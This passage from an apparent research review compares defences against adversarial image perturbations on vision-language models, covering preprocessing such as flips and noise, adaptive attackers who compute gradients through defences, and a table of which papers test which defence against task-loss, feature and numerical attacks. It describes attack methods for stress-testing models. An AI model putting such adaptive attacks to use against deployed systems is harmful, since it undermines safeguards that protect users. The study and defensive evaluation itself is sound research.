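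Input preprocessing changes the image before the model receives it, so in principle it can disrupt a perturbation computed for any objective. Pulfer and colleagues say that resizing or flipping the image stops their feature attack. Using a horizontal flip as a defence would lower their classifier's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Random noise might work even better against a perturbation that depends on exact rounding, because it changes which values the computer rounds up or down.

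An attacker who knows about the preprocessing can compute gradients through it, and transfer attacks such as SIA already optimise perturbations over random transformations. In the medical-image experiments, pixel noise raised the AUC of one attacked encoder from 0.104 to 0.828, but the attacker had not adapted to the noise. When the same study let attackers compute gradients through other defences, AUC fell to about zero on most encoders with defences that had kept it at 0.858 or higher. Wong and colleagues do not test preprocessing against their numerical attack.

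### No test against all three objectives

| Defence | Task-loss attack | Feature attack | Numerical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA and FARE encoders | Schlarmann and colleagues | Mei and colleagues, *PA-Attack* | No test |
| Full fine-tuning | Pulfer and colleagues, original weights only | Pulfer and colleagues, original weights only | No test |
| Higher precision | No test | No test | Wong and colleagues |
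| Lipschitz bound on a large vision-language model | No test | No test | No test |

*Which papers discussed here test each defence against each kind of attack.*

None of these papers tests one defence against all three objectives. The experiment would be simple, because the FARE encoder is public and fits into LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Wong and colleagues already attack. A researcher would test LLaVA with its original encoder and then with FARE, each time computing a new numerical attack and running a task-loss attack and a feature attack on the same images at the same perturbation budget.

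The result would also help show how the numerical attack works. If it works mainly by displacing the encoder's features, FARE should reduce its damage about as much as it does for a feature attack. If the damage comes from arithmetic inside the language model, replacing the encoder should help much less.
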